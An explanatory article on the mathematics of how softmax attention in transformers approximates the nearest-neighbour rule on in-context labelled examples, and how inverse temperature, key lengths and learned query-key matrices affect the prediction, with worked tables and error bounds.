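# How softmax attention approximates the nearest-neighbour rule on in-context examples, and how the sharpness of its weights controls the prediction

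## What are in-context examples, softmax attention and the nearest-neighbour rule?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, uses softmax attention to combine information from different places in its input. For each position, softmax attention computes a weighted average over the input, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. The nearest-neighbour rule, a simpler and older idea, gives a new item the label of the most similar item that already has one. When a prompt contains labelled examples, called in-context examples, an attention layer can output a weighted average of their labels. If nearly all the weight falls on the most similar example, the average is close to that example's label, so the layer approximates the nearest-neighbour rule. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor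 In Context* that a single attention layer can learn to do this through training in a simplified setting.

### Learning from a prompt

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied it in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the prompt, followed by a final input for the model to complete. With the same parameters each time, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

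Brown and colleagues left open whether "in-context learning" means learning a new task from the prompt or only recognising one from training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several accounts of what a model does with its examples, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent and linear regression. Nearest-neighbour prediction is another possible account, and an unusually concrete one, because it specifies which example determines the answer.

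Suppose a prompt contains three short film reviews with labels. "Slow at first, then wonderful" is labelled positive. "Slow from start to finish" and "A waste of good actors" are both labelled negative. The prompt ends with "Slow to begin, but worth the wait", and the model must supply the missing label. The three labelled reviews are the in-context examples, written (x_i, y_i) for i = 1 to n, with n = 3 here. The last review is the query, written q.

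A transformer works on vectors rather than words. The largest GPT-3 model used vectors with 12,288 coordinates, but two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose each review becomes a two-dimensional vector of length one, with its position invented for illustration. A positive label is +1 and a negative label is −1.

### From prompt to tokens

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, each of them a vector. Theorists who study in-context learning usually pack one whole example into one token, with the input on top and the label underneath. The query gets a token of the same shape with a zero in the label slot. For the film reviews this gives four columns:

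| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, first coordinate | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Input, second coordinate | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Label | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With inputs in d dimensions, the table has d + 1 rows and n + 1 columns. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) uses this layout. Li and colleagues add a row that holds a 1 for the query and a 0 for every example, so that the layer can tell the query from the examples. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...* (Wu and Cao, 2026) instead appends a code for each token's position.

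The layout is considerably simpler than a real prompt, where the words of one review spread over several tokens and the label comes after them. A language model therefore has to combine the input and label before any layer can treat them as a pair, and the theory assumes that this has already happened.

### Query, key and value

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and described attention in terms of three kinds of vector. An attention layer multiplies tokens by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce queries, keys and values. It then compares the query at one position with the keys, turns the results into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values.

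*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) explains the names using a database whose keys are surnames and whose values are first names. Looking up "Li" returns "Mu". If that record is missing, a search that allows near matches may return the value for "Lipton" instead. Attention is a softer lookup in which every record contributes to the answer and better matches contribute more.

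For labelled examples the matrices can have a very simple form. Collins and colleagues set the label row and column of W_Q and W_K to zero, so that only the inputs enter the comparison. Their W_V does the reverse and passes on only the label. The key then comes from x_i, the value is y_i, and the prediction appears in the slot where the query's token had its zero. (The word "query" does double duty: it names both the unlabelled input and the vector that W_Q makes from it. When W_Q leaves inputs unchanged, the two coincide.)

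The output for one query is

ŷ = Σ_i w_i y_i, with w_i = exp(β s_i) / Σ_j exp(β s_j).

Here s_i is the score, which measures how well example i matches the query. The simplest choice is the inner product of q and x_i, which is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The second formula, the softmax, multiplies each score by β, exponentiates the result and divides by the sum of these exponentials, so the attention weights w_i are all positive and sum to one. The prediction therefore always lies within the range of the labels in the prompt. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Statisticians call this kind of local weighted average kernel regression.

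The factor β is the inverse temperature. The name comes from physics, and temperature itself is 1/β. (It is a different thing from the temperature setting in a chatbot, which acts on the final choice of the next word.) For the film reviews, the numbers at two values of β are:

| Example | Label | Score | Squared distance to query | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow at first, then wonderful" | +1 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.392 | 0.814 |
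| "Slow from start to finish" | −1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.334 | 0.164 |
| "A waste of good actors" | −1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.022 |

The sign of the prediction gives the class. At β = 1 the prediction is 0.392 − 0.334 − 0.274, or about −0.22, so the layer classifies the new review as negative. Raising β to 10, with the same examples, labels and scores, changes the prediction to about +0.63, so the layer classifies the review as positive.

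The sequence also contains the query's own token. A vector of length one has an inner product of 1 with itself and a smaller one with any other vector of that length. If the softmax included the query's token, its placeholder zero would therefore get the largest weight, and the prediction at β = 10 would fall from 0.63 to 0.28. Collins and colleagues avoid this by summing over only the n examples, as in the formula above. Li and colleagues keep the query's token in the denominator but start training with a large negative entry in the weight matrix, which suppresses the token's score much as a mask would.

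### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule finds the example whose input is closest to the query and predicts that example's label. If i* is the index i that minimises the distance ‖q − x_i‖, the prediction is y_{i*}. The other labels have no influence, even if their examples are almost as close to the query. For the film reviews, the rule picks the first example, at squared distance 0.08, and predicts positive.

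The definition requires a unique closest example. Li and colleagues assume there is one, which is a mild assumption because an exact tie has probability zero when inputs come from a continuous distribution. *Random Voronoi Networks* (2026) instead breaks ties by a fixed rule. The common extension to K nearest neighbours takes a majority vote or an average over the K closest examples. The plain rule is the case K = 1, often written 1-NN.

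The nearest-neighbour rule divides the space into Voronoi cells, one for each example. An example's cell is the region that lies closer to it than to any other example. The cells fill the space and overlap only at their borders. The border between two neighbouring cells lies halfway between their examples, at right angles to the line that joins them. The rule gives a query the label of the example whose cell it falls in. *Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* (2019) points out that there is no need to construct the cells in practice, since a search for the closest example gives the same answer.

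With the three film reviews, the cells are wedges that meet at the centre of the circle. The wedge of "Slow at first, then wonderful" is 45 degrees wide and contains the query. That wedge is labelled positive, and the other two are labelled negative. The map quickly becomes more intricate as the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues draw one for 500 points on a sphere with random labels, and it is an irregular patchwork of two colours. The nearest-neighbour prediction is constant within a patch and jumps at the border. The softmax average has no jumps at any finite β, because its weights change smoothly as the query moves.

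### Where β sits in a real transformer

A standard transformer uses a fixed scaling factor instead of a separate parameter β. Vaswani and colleagues divide every inner product of query and key by √d_k, where d_k is the number of coordinates in each of those vectors. In their model d_k was 64, so the factor was 1/8. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the inner product has variance d_k, so its typical size grows like √d_k. They scaled the products because they suspected that large ones push the softmax into a region where its gradients, which training uses to adjust parameters, become extremely small.

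The learned matrices also scale the scores, so β depends on them as well as on 1/√d_k. Doubling every entry of W_Q doubles every score, which has the same effect as doubling β. In the simplest case, W_K and W_Q combine into c times the identity matrix, which changes the lengths of vectors but not their directions. The quantity inside the exponential is then c/√d_k times the inner product of q and x_i, so β = c/√d_k. Training can change c, and therefore the sharpness of attention. More general matrices can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which may change which example counts as the best match.

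Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, split the score into its parts:

score = (length of query × length of key / √d_h) × cosine of the angle between them,

where d_h is their symbol for d_k. The length of the query multiplies all the scores for that query equally, so it acts as an inverse temperature, and one that can differ from query to query within the same layer. The length of a key works differently. It scales the score of one token only, and so can favour an example for reasons other than the direction in which it points. Trained models do use this. When Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths between sequences in a standard model of 190 million parameters, its prediction loss rose by 0.188. The assumption that similarity alone sets the weights is therefore an idealisation for models of this type.

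It is closer to the truth in models that normalise their queries and keys. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) proposed rescaling both to length one and replacing 1/√d_k with a learned number g. The score before scaling is then a cosine, between −1 and 1, and g is β. Two recent families of language models, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, also normalise queries and keys. The usual variant gives each vector a length of about √d_h and then multiplies its coordinates by learned gains that all tokens share. If every gain is one and the scores are still divided by √d_h, β is √d_h, which is 8 for vectors of 64 coordinates. In the normalised version of the 190-million-parameter model, shuffling key lengths raised the loss by only 0.00012.

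Papers differ in where they put these factors. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) keeps 1/√d_k inside the score and adds a separate temperature τ, so β = 1/τ. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, also keep 1/√d_k in the score and write β outside it, and describe models in which β grows with prompt length. The algebra is the same in each case, but a value of β can be interpreted only alongside the scores it multiplies.

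Zhang and colleagues describe two special cases of attention. If all the weights are equal, the output is the plain average of the values. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the output is a single stored value, as in an ordinary database lookup. Softmax gives exactly equal weights at β = 0. With two or more examples, it never gives a weight of exactly 1 at any finite β, because an exponential is never zero. Even a weight close to 1 may belong to an example that isn't the nearest. The remaining questions are when the weighted average is close to one example's label, and when that example is the nearest one.

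## How do attention weights favour the nearest example, and what does sharpness change?

Attention compares vectors by their inner products, while the nearest-neighbour rule compares them by distance. When all the vectors have length one, the two comparisons give the same ranking. To see why, expand the squared distance between the query and an example:

‖q − x_i‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x_i‖² − 2 q·x_i.

When the query q and the example x_i both have length one, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 q·x_i. A larger inner product means a smaller distance, so the example with the highest score is the nearest one.

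The same identity determines how fast the weights fall with distance. Rearranging it gives q·x_i = 1 − ‖q − x_i‖²/2, and the softmax exponentiates β times this score:

exp(β q·x_i) = exp(β) × exp(−β‖q − x_i‖²/2).

The factor exp(β) is the same for every example, so it cancels. The attention weights are therefore proportional to a Gaussian function (a bell curve) of distance, centred on the query. The examples need to have the same length, but the query can have a different length r, because this multiplies every exponential by the same extra factor, which also cancels.

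### The ratio of two weights

Dividing one attention weight by another removes the sum they share:

w_i / w_j = exp(β (s_i − s_j)).

If i is the nearest example and j is a competitor, the difference in brackets is the score gap γ, and the ratio is exp(βγ). For unit vectors, γ is half the difference between the two squared distances.

The ratio between two examples' weights doesn't depend on any other example, so adding examples to the prompt shrinks all the existing weights by the same proportion. Doubling β squares the ratio, so a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. The ratio of the nearest example's weight to any other example's weight exceeds one at every positive β, so the nearest example always has the largest weight, and β only changes how much larger it is.

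At β = 0 the weights are equal, and the prediction is the plain average of the labels. As β grows without limit, so does the ratio between the top-scoring example's weight and that of any lower-scoring example, and all the weight goes to the top one. In a bound that Wu and Cao derive, a lower-scoring example's weight shrinks exponentially in the product of the scale and the gap between its score and the top score.

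Ties are an exception. If m examples share the top score, the ratio between any two of their weights is exp(0) = 1 at every β, so each weight tends to 1/m as β grows. The prediction then tends to the average of their labels, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule must return one of them.

*Kuramoto Attention* (2026) obtains the same weights from a trade-off. One unit of weight is divided among the examples to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the average mismatch with the query. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of the weights from equal shares, multiplied by the temperature 1/β. The softmax weights are the only division that minimises this sum. A high temperature penalises unequal shares heavily and keeps the weights nearly equal, while lowering it lets the weight concentrate on the best match.

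### Four examples on a circle

Suppose the query is at 0° on the unit circle and four examples are at 10°, 30°, 60° and 120°, with labels +1, −1, −1 and +1. Each example's score is the cosine of its angle. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts +1, the label of the example at 10°.

| Example | Label | Score | Squared distance | Weight at β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
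| 10° | +1 | 0.985 | 0.030 | 0.366 | 0.609 | 0.915 | 0.997 |
| 30° | −1 | 0.866 | 0.268 | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| 60° | −1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 120° | +1 | −0.500 | 3.000 | 0.083 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Prediction** | | | | **−0.10** | **0.22** | **0.83** | **0.995** |

(The zeros are rounded.)

At β = 0, the prediction is exactly zero because the two positive and two negative labels each get a quarter of the weight. At β = 1, the nearest example has the largest weight, but the prediction has the wrong sign. Increasing the sharpness from zero therefore makes the prediction worse at first, then better.

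The farthest example causes this. Differentiating the softmax gives

dw_i/dβ = w_i (s_i − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score under the current weights. An example gains weight while its score is above that average and loses weight once it is below. At β = 0 the average is 0.46. The 120° example is far below it, at −0.5, and loses weight almost twice as fast as the 10° example gains it. Both are positive, so the positive side loses most of its second vote before the nearest example is strong enough to win alone. The prediction reaches its lowest point, about −0.10, near β = 1.

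As β rises, the average score rises too, and more examples fall below it. The 60° example starts to lose weight almost immediately. The 30° example keeps gaining until β is about 2.8, where it holds 0.36 of the weight, and then declines. The prediction crosses zero at about β = 2.6, and above that value the layer classifies the query correctly. Its output is still a blend, though, and even at β = 5 the 30° example has a third of the weight.

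By β = 20, the other two examples have little effect on the prediction. The gap between the first two scores is 0.119, so the ratio of their weights is exp(20 × 0.119), or about 11. At β = 50, the ratio is about 380.

The nearest example's influence depends more on the gap between its similarity to the query and that of the next nearest example than on how close it is. Moving the query from 0° to 10° puts it exactly on the nearest example, but at β = 5 the prediction falls from 0.22 to 0.05, because the query also moves towards the negative example at 30° and the gap shrinks from 0.119 to 0.060. At 20° the query is equally close to the 10° and 30° examples, and the prediction tends to zero as β grows. At 19° the nearest example still dominates when β is large enough, but it needs a β of about 380 to get ten times the weight of the 30° example, compared with about 19 when the query is at 0°.

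Attention can spread its weight over several keys even when one of them matches the query exactly. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has an example in which one key equals the query and two others score 1 and 2 lower. The exact match gets only 67% of the weight. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises its share to 99.995%.

### Kernel regression and its bandwidth

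Statisticians had studied this weighted average decades before attention existed. It carries the names of Nadaraya, whose *On Estimating Regression* (1964) examined how an approximation to a regression line behaves as the sample grows, and Watson, who published *Smooth Regression Analysis* (1964) in the same year. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts

ŷ(q) = Σ_i y_i K((q − x_i)/h) / Σ_j K((q − x_j)/h).

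The kernel K is a function that gives nearby points more weight, and the bandwidth h is the distance scale over which the weight falls. For the Gaussian kernel, K(u) = exp(−‖u‖²/2).

Comparing exponents with the attention weights gives 1/h² = β. The bandwidth h is therefore 1/√β, the square root of the temperature, as Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues point out in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026). For examples of equal length, the attention weights match the Gaussian kernel's weights exactly. Santos and colleagues also pair other attention functions with kernels that, unlike the Gaussian, reach zero at a finite distance.

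Because of the square root, halving the bandwidth requires four times the β. In the four-point example, β = 1, 5, 20 and 50 correspond to bandwidths of 1, 0.45, 0.22 and 0.14. The examples lie at distances of 0.17, 0.52, 1 and 1.73 from the query. At β = 1 the bandwidth equals the distance to the third example, so the three nearest examples have substantial weights. At β = 50 the second example is almost four bandwidths from the query.

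With vectors of length one, the standard scaling of a transformer would favour the nearest example only weakly. Santos and colleagues note that dividing scores by √d corresponds to a bandwidth of d^(1/4). For d = 64 that is 2.83, while no two points on a unit sphere are more than 2 apart. The largest possible ratio between two weights would be exp(2/8), or 1.28, so the layer would return something close to the plain average of all the labels.

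Unnormalised queries and keys don't have this problem because their lengths are much greater than one, and models that normalise them use a larger factor. In *nGPT* (2024), a transformer keeps its vectors on a sphere, and the inner product of two normalised vectors has an expected variance of 1/d_k, so multiplying by √d_k brings the variance back to one. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* uses a learned factor whose starting value depends on the length of the training sequences.

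In its kernel form, attention always makes a prediction, even for a query far from every example, because the weights always sum to one. At a small bandwidth, that prediction is the label of the nearest example, however far away it is.

McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, object to the small-bandwidth limit on related grounds. They argue that the layer has no mechanism for generalising in this limit, because it can return only stored values. This objection is stronger for numerical labels, where the right answer may lie between two stored ones. For class labels, a classifier should return a stored value, and the nearest-neighbour rule extends to new inputs by giving each one the label of its nearest example.

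### When a long example beats a near one

If the examples have different lengths, the nearest example may not have the largest inner product with the query. If we keep only the 10° and 60° examples and stretch the second to length 3, it moves to (1.5, 2.6). Its inner product with the query is then 1.5, compared with 0.985 for the 10° example, but its distance from the query is 2.65, compared with 0.17.

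At β = 5, the long example gets 93% of the weight and the prediction is −0.86, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule gives +1. Raising β increases the error because it shifts more weight to the highest-scoring example, which is now the wrong one. Stretching that example to about twice its original length would have been enough to give it the highest score.

An exact copy of the query does not always have the largest inner product with it. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (Bruch, 2024) gives the case of a collection that contains a vector v and a longer copy αv, with α > 1. When the query is v, its inner product with αv is larger than its inner product with v.

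How often this happens depends on the data. Bruch proves that if the coordinates are independent, identically distributed and centred on zero, the probability that a stored vector is its own best match tends to one as the dimension grows. In simulations with 100,000 vectors, the same held for some distributions that are not centred on zero. Among real collections, a vector was likely to be its own best match in some but clearly not in others. The theorem covers only queries that are themselves in the collection, where the nearest example is most easily the best match.

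For examples of any length, the weights are

w_i ∝ exp(−β‖q − x_i‖²/2) × exp(β‖x_i‖²/2).

The first factor is the Gaussian kernel, and the second gives longer vectors more weight. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, find that Gaussian weights include a penalty on long vectors that attention lacks, so long vectors can dominate the attention weights.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, interprets the bonus probabilistically. Suppose the query is a copy of one of the keys with added Gaussian noise of variance 1/β, and we want to infer which key it came from. If all the keys are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives exactly the Gaussian kernel weights. Plain inner-product attention gives the right probabilities only if each key's prior probability is proportional to exp(β‖x_i‖²/2), which favours long keys.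 For the stretched example at β = 5, this prior favours the long key by about 500 million to one before the query is seen. Such odds seem hard to justify for any labelling task, although a trained model might use a modest bonus to mark some tokens as generally important.

Length also depends on where the origin is. If the query and all four original examples move up by one unit, the distances stay the same but the inner products change. The 30° and 60° examples now tie for first place, and the nearest example comes third. A shared offset in the vectors that represent a prompt's examples could therefore disrupt the ranking, even if the examples were perfectly positioned relative to each other.

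One fix is to rescale every example to length one. This restores the link between score and distance, but the distance between rescaled vectors depends only on the angle between them. *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (2012) illustrates how a single query can have three different best matches. For a query at (1, 0), the point (3, 0) has the smallest angle, (1, 0.5) is the nearest, and (4, 2) has the largest inner product. Rescaling discards any information that length carries about the label, so it is the right fix when length carries none.

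The other repair keeps the lengths and removes the bonus, by subtracting half the squared norm of the key:

s_i = q·x_i − ‖x_i‖²/2 = (‖q‖² − ‖q − x_i‖²)/2.

The nearest example then gets the highest score, whatever the examples' lengths. In the two-point case, the long example's score falls from 1.5 to −3, while the near one's falls only to 0.485. Bruch shows that an ordinary inner product can compute these scores if each stored vector has its squared norm as an extra coordinate and the query has −1/2 in the same position.

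An attention layer can't compute that extra coordinate, because W_K is a linear map and cannot square its inputs. An earlier layer or the input encoding has to supply it. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, use an encoding that lists a constant, every coordinate and every product of two coordinates. They prove that softmax attention on these features can reproduce a Gaussian kernel exactly, with no condition on lengths, but the token size grows with the square of the dimension. Their proof constructs the matrices by hand, so it shows that a layer can represent the kernel but not whether training would find those matrices.

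Inner-product attention also always favours the nearest example if distance is measured in a different space. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) describes a standard construction from search engineering. Each example gets the extra coordinate √(M₀² − ‖x_i‖²), where M₀ is at least the length of the longest example, and the query gets a zero. Every example now has length M₀ and the inner products are unchanged, so the example with the largest inner product is the query's nearest neighbour on a sphere with one more dimension. With M₀ = 3, the squared distances in the two-point case become 8.03 for the near example and 7 for the long one, so the long one is now nearer. The attention weights are therefore still those of a Gaussian kernel, using distances in the larger space. Whether this counts as the nearest-neighbour rule depends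 on whether those distances are related to the labels.

### A learned similarity

With learned query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, the score becomes qᵀMx_i, where M combines the two matrices, as in the model of Li and colleagues. *Cubit* (2026) treats attention as kernel regression in which training shapes both the similarity function and the values to average. According to Craig and Tibshirani, attention differs from classical Nadaraya–Watson regression mainly in that it learns what counts as similar from the training labels, instead of using a given distance between inputs.

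A simple M can change which example is nearest. Let v be the unit vector at 60° and let M = vvᵀ. The learned distance then depends only on each input's coordinate along v, which is 0.5 for the query and 0.64, 0.87, 1 and 0.5 for the four examples in order. The example at 120° is the farthest from the query on the circle, but it has the same coordinate along v, so it is the nearest under the learned distance. If that coordinate determines the label, the example at 120° is a better choice than the one at 10°.

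However, neither of them gets the highest attention score. The score is the query's coordinate times the example's, so the example at 60° scores highest because its coordinate is the largest. The inputs all had length one, but their images under M do not, so length again raises the score. Normalising the inputs is therefore not enough when M does more than rotate and rescale. The normalisation has to come after the projection, as in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* and *nGPT*.

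Separate query and key matrices can also make attention favour examples that are not the closest to the query. Suppose W_Q rotates the query by 60° and W_K leaves the examples unchanged. The best match for a query at 0° is then the example at 60°, and an exact copy of the query would score only 0.5. Such a layer gives the most weight to examples that stand in a certain relation to the query, rather than to those most similar to it. This is useful in language, for instance to match a pronoun to its noun, but it is not the nearest-neighbour rule on the original inputs.

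The raw distance between a trained model's queries and keys can be misleading. *AttentionViz* (2023) lists two changes that alter these distances but leave every attention weight the same: adding the same vector to all the keys, and multiplying all the queries by a constant while dividing all the keys by it. The paper chooses the shift and scale that make distance track the attention score as closely as possible. In its example of a head with a close fit, from the language model BERT, query–key distance and inner product have a correlation of −0.983. This shows that distance can describe a real head well, but one illustrative head can't show how common this is.

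Craig and Tibshirani's own method for tabular data provides some evidence that a learned similarity helps. It weights the training examples by a similarity learned from the labels, then fits a linear model with those weights. It had a lower error than K-nearest neighbours on 11 of 12 public datasets, though the linear model may account for part of the gain. The choice of similarity did matter, as weights from a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) greatly outperformed weights from an inner product with a diagonal matrix.

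We can separate the scale of M from its direction by writing M = c M̂, where M̂ has a fixed size, for instance a largest stretching factor of one. The direction M̂ determines which features count and therefore how the examples rank. The scale c acts as β and does not change the ranking. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that only the order of the scores matters in the sharp limit. In that limit, M̂ alone therefore determines which example is chosen.

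At a finite scale c, the sharpness of the weights also depends on the learned similarity M̂, because M̂ sets the gaps between the examples' scores. In the four-point case, the top example has ten times the weight of the runner-up when c is about 19 if M̂ is the identity, but about 34 if M̂ = vvᵀ. The same scale can therefore give sharp attention under one learned similarity and a blend of examples under another.

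A layer can also have a good direction but a small scale, in which case it ranks the examples correctly but still returns a blend of their labels. With a poor direction and a large scale, it copies a single label almost perfectly, but from the wrong example. Nearly all the weight then sits on one example, as it does under the nearest-neighbour rule, so sharp attention weights alone cannot distinguish the two.

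## When does the prediction equal the nearest example's label?

With labels of +1 and −1, softmax attention at any finite β returns the nearest example's label exactly only if every example in the prompt has that label. Every example gets some weight, so any example with the opposite label moves the prediction away from the nearest example's label. The error depends on β, on the number of examples with the opposite label, and on how far their scores fall below the nearest example's. The argument below assumes that the nearest example has the highest score, as it does when all vectors have length one.

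### A bound on the error

Let the labels lie between −R and R, and let m be the number of examples whose label differs from the nearest example's. Let γ be the score gap between the nearest example and the highest-scoring of these m. Then

|ŷ − y_{i*}| ≤ 2R · m · exp(−βγ).

The proof is short. Because the weights sum to one, the error is a weighted sum of differences between labels:

ŷ − y_{i*} = Σ_j w_j (y_j − y_{i*}).

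Examples with the same label as the nearest one contribute zero to the error, whatever their weight. In each of the m remaining terms, the labels differ by at most 2R. Since w_{i*} is at most one, the weight w_j is at most w_j / w_{i*}. This ratio equals exp(−β(s_{i*} − s_j)), which is at most exp(−βγ). Adding up the m terms gives the bound 2mR exp(−βγ).

To guarantee an error of at most ε, it is therefore enough that

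β ≥ ln(2Rm/ε)/γ.

Suppose R = 1, 50 examples carry the other label, the gap is 0.05 and the prediction should be within 0.01 of the nearest label. Then β must be at least ln(10,000)/0.05, or about 184. A gap of 0.05 is a difference of 0.1 in squared distance, the separation Li and colleagues used for their well-separated test prompts. Halving the gap doubles the required β to about 368, while doubling the number of opposing examples instead adds only about 14 to the original 184.

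Versions of this bound exist in several fields. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) treats attention as associative memory, a network that retrieves stored patterns, and proves that the retrieval error falls exponentially as a pattern's separation from the others grows. *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026) derives such a bound in two steps. It first shows that the error is at most twice the longest pattern's length times the weight on the other patterns, and then that this weight is at most the number of other patterns times exp(−β × separation).

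Many of the other labelled examples may have the same label as the nearest one, whereas in an associative memory every other pattern is a wrong answer. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a condition for the top example to take nearly all the weight, which depends on the gap to the runner-up and on the number of competitors, n − 1. For the prediction to match the nearest example's label, only competitors with a different label need to be considered, which can lower the required β considerably. Suppose there are 101 examples, and the runner-up has the same label as the nearest example but is only 0.01 behind it. By the paper's condition, a β of about 990 puts 99.5% of the weight on the nearest example, which keeps the prediction within 0.01 of its label. If the closest of the 50 examples with a different label is 0.05 behind, a β of 184 is enough for the same accuracy,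 though the weight may still be spread over several examples.

Weight on other examples with the nearest example's label is harmless only because the layer averages labels. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (Le, Lok and colleagues, 2026) studies a softmax layer that averages the inputs instead. Its task is to estimate a threshold below which all labels are positive, and the ideal answer is close to the largest positive input. Weight on negative examples causes some of the error. The rest comes from the spread of weight among positive examples, which leaves a bias inversely proportional to the sharpness. This spread would cause no error if the layer averaged labels, because every positive example has the label +1.

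Numerical labels almost all differ, so m is usually n − 1 and γ is the gap to the second-nearest example. The factor 2R then often makes the error bound much too loose. If the two nearest examples are labelled 20.1 and 20.3 and share all the weight equally, the error is only 0.1, even if other labels in the prompt range from −50 to 50.

### Getting the class right

A classifier with labels of ±1 needs only the right sign, which takes less sharpness. The prediction has the sign of the nearest label whenever the opposing examples hold less than half the weight in total. The nearest example alone outweighs all m of them if m · exp(−βγ) is below one, that is, if

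β > ln(m)/γ.

In the numerical example this is ln(50)/0.05, or about 78, less than half of the 184 needed for the value. With a single opposing example, ln(m) is zero, so the sign is right at every positive β.

The least favourable prompt has one positive example, with 50 negative ones that all score exactly 0.05 lower:

| β | Weight on the wrong label | Prediction | Actual error | Bound on the error |
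|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | −0.61 | 1.61 | 8.21 |
| 78.2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 184.2 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For this prompt, the sign condition is exact, and the bound on the value is nearly exact when β is large. The bound is useless when β is small, because the error can never exceed 2 anyway.

Both conditions are sufficient but usually not necessary. In the four-example prompt on the circle, two examples have the wrong label and the gap is 0.119. The sign condition guarantees the right sign from β = 5.8, but the sign is already right from about 2.6. The condition treats both negative examples as if they were at 30°, though one is at 60°, and it ignores the positive example at 120°. Hayase and Karakida use a finer count of how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score, and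 this count matters for how β should grow with prompt length.

Agreement among neighbours can lower the required β much further. Suppose k examples, including the nearest, share its label, and each scores at least γ above every one of the m opposing examples. Their combined weight exceeds that of the opposing examples once β exceeds ln(m/k)/γ. With k = 10, m = 50 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is about 32, compared with 78 for k = 1. If 60 examples, including the nearest, are positive and 50 are negative, the prediction has the right sign even at β = 0, where it is the plain average of the labels, 10/110 or about 0.09.

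In that last case, the layer predicts the same class as the nearest-neighbour rule but does not follow the rule. If the nearest example's label changes to −1 and the others stay the same, the average is still positive, at 8/110, while the nearest-neighbour rule predicts −1. Matching classes are therefore weak evidence that a layer uses the nearest example, unless the test includes prompts where the nearest example disagrees with the majority.

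With more than two classes, the required sharpness depends on how the labels are encoded. Li and colleagues number the classes from 1 to M and round the prediction to the nearest integer, which gives the right class if the error is below one half. Since two labels can differ by as much as M − 1, the bound guarantees this once β exceeds ln(2(M − 1)m)/γ. For ten classes and the same m and γ as before, this threshold is about 136. Rounding can also produce a class that no example has. For instance, equal weights on classes 1 and 3 give class 2. Giving each class its own output coordinate avoids this, because each coordinate is then the total weight on that class. The nearest example's class has the largest total once β exceeds ln(m)/γ, as with two classes.

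### Ties and borders between cells

If two examples with different labels are tied as the nearest to the query, γ is zero and no β breaks the tie. The extreme case is a prompt that repeats the same input with conflicting labels, because the copies tie for every query. Copies with the same label don't cause this problem. If the nearest examples are three copies labelled +1, +1 and −1, the prediction tends to their average, 1/3, as β grows, so its sign gives the majority vote. When labels are noisy, this may well be better than picking one copy.

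*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a bound that covers such groups. The bound applies to any set of examples that includes the top-scoring one, and it depends on the gap between the top score and the best score outside the set. When the temperature is low enough relative to this gap, the softmax weights are close to those of a softmax over the set alone. If every example in the set has the same label, the prediction is then close to that label, however the weight is divided within the set.

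*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can break ties. The layer adds a small bonus to each score based on the example's position, so that the last (or first) of the tied examples scores highest. The bonus must be too small to overturn a real difference in scores, and the bonuses at neighbouring positions differ by only 1/(2n), so the scores need a scale factor proportional to n to separate them. Applied to labelled examples, this would recover a nearest-neighbour rule that breaks ties by prompt order, but it would require much sharper attention.

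Exact ties are not a concern with continuous inputs, but near-ties are. For unit vectors, the score gap between two examples has a simple geometric form:

γ = (distance from the query to the border) × (distance between the two examples),

where the border is the flat surface halfway between them. The gap therefore falls steadily to zero as a query approaches the border of its Voronoi cell. Borders between cells with the same label don't matter, since the prediction is the same on both sides.

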